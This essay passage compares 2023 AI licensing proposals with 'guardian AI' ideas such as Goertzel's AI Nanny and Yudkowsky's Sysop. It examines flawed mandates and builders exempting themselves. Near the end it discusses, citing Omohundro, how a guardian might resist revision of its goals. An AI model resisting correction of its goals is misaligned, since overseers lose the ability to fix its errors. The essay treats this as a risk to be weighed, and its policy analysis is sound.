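Some writers have imagined giving an AI the job of preventing dangerous AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Sysop" (system operator), a superintelligence that would run the physical world roughly as an operating system runs a computer. It would let people do anything except harm others against their will.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed something less powerful in a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would have worldwide surveillance. It would delay the creation of far more intelligent machines until people understood how to create them safely. Goertzel wanted it to have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would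 hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Nobody has built a guardian AI, and nothing OpenAI or Microsoft requested in 2023 amounted to one. The conclusions below are inferred from the licensing episode and depend on a guardian doing exactly what its builder wrote. Much of the research on AI safety concerns whether it would.

A licensing law needs a threshold, just as a guardian AI needs a definition of the threat. People can choose either one honestly and still base it on what they happened to study, and either can go out of date. Hot Air published an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic's sample bill set the threshold for frontier models at about 1% of the computing such models now use. If so, a congressional aide could quickly correct it. The builder of a guardian AI would have to notice a mistake in its definition before switching the AI on, or keep some way of correcting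 the definition afterwards.

The exemption for small developers in licensing corresponds to whatever the guardian leaves unrestricted. One exemption would be very hard to avoid, because somebody has to maintain the guardian and perhaps train its replacement, which would mean building the kind of system that it stops everyone else from building. The guardian's builder would therefore have a good technical reason to exempt itself, and that exemption would be worth more than any licence.

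The evaluator corresponds to whoever checks the guardian's conduct. The argument about redactions would apply more strongly here, because publishing how the guardian detects dangerous projects would help people evade it. The builder could therefore sincerely refuse to show outsiders what they would most need to see.

Altman accepted in 2023 that licences could be withdrawn. The equivalent for a guardian AI would be an outside body with the power to revise its mandate and redirect it against the company that built it.

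### A mandate written by a licence-holder

Suppose a licensed company builds a guardian AI and gives it a mandate to stop unlicensed training above 10²⁷ operations. Three developers then start training.

| Developer | Operations | Licensed? | Would the model be dangerous? | The guardian's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company that wrote the mandate | 5 × 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | Allows it |
| A large rival | 2 × 10²⁷ | No | No | Stops it |
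| A small group with a more efficient method | 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Allows it |

The guardian has followed its mandate exactly and got all three cases wrong. One error removes a competitor of the company that wrote the mandate, and another spares the company itself. The company need not have planned either error, because a company that trusts its own safety work would naturally treat "licensed" as roughly the same as "safe".

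The guardian's behaviour also depends heavily on what "unlicensed" refers to. If the guardian consults a public agency's current register, the agency can license the rival or withdraw the author's licence, and the guardian will act accordingly. Capturing the agency would then be extremely valuable. If the author instead copied the register into the mandate at launch, the agency's later decisions would have no effect, and no new company could ever join the list.

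The author could drop licences and tell the guardian to stop any training with more than a 1% chance of producing a model that could kill a million people. This might get all three cases right, but only if the guardian could estimate that chance, and it would probably first learn to do this from the builder's own tests. Someone would also have to choose 1% rather than 0.1% or 10%.

### Where the comparison fails

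In 2023 OpenAI could only ask for licensing, and senators, researchers and rival companies could all contest the proposal before any law passed. Whoever builds a guardian AI might not have to ask anyone. They could write its mandate in private and switch it on, so public debate might start too late to matter.

A law is also easier to undo. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted about 15 months. A guardian AI might resist revision. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because it would do worse at the original goal afterward. Goertzel wanted some of this resistance, since a guardian that anyone could redirect would be useless or worse. Designers may find a way to make a powerful system accept correction, but they would then have to decide whose corrections it accepts.

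The harm from a drafting error depends on how long the error lasts. If the chance of correcting a bad definition is 20% each year, the average wait is five years (1 / 0.2), and if the chance is 1%, the wait is 100 years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a flaw that would be tolerable in a statute might be disastrous in a guardian, even if the same honest people wrote both.

The comparison overlooks some advantages a guardian AI would have over a licensing agency. Companies capture agencies partly through dinners, campaign money and the prospect of well-paid jobs, none of which would tempt a machine. A guardian might also be able to enforce its rules on criminals and foreign laboratories, which Howard thought no licensing agency could do. But a company able to build a guardian would hardly need help against its competitors. The danger would be the company's power over everyone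 else, which is barely covered in the literature on regulatory capture because that literature is mostly about prices and market share.

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, partly so that nobody would have a motive to fight over who programmed it. Nobody knows how to do this, and whoever tried would still have to choose how to work out what people would want.

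A simpler check for both licences and mandates is to ask the author to accept the same text with a rival as the licence-holder. This can be done without knowing the author's motives. A company that mainly fears the technology should be able to accept if the rival is careful. It may refuse because it honestly believes that no rival is careful enough. That belief might be correct, but the company should not be the only one to judge it.
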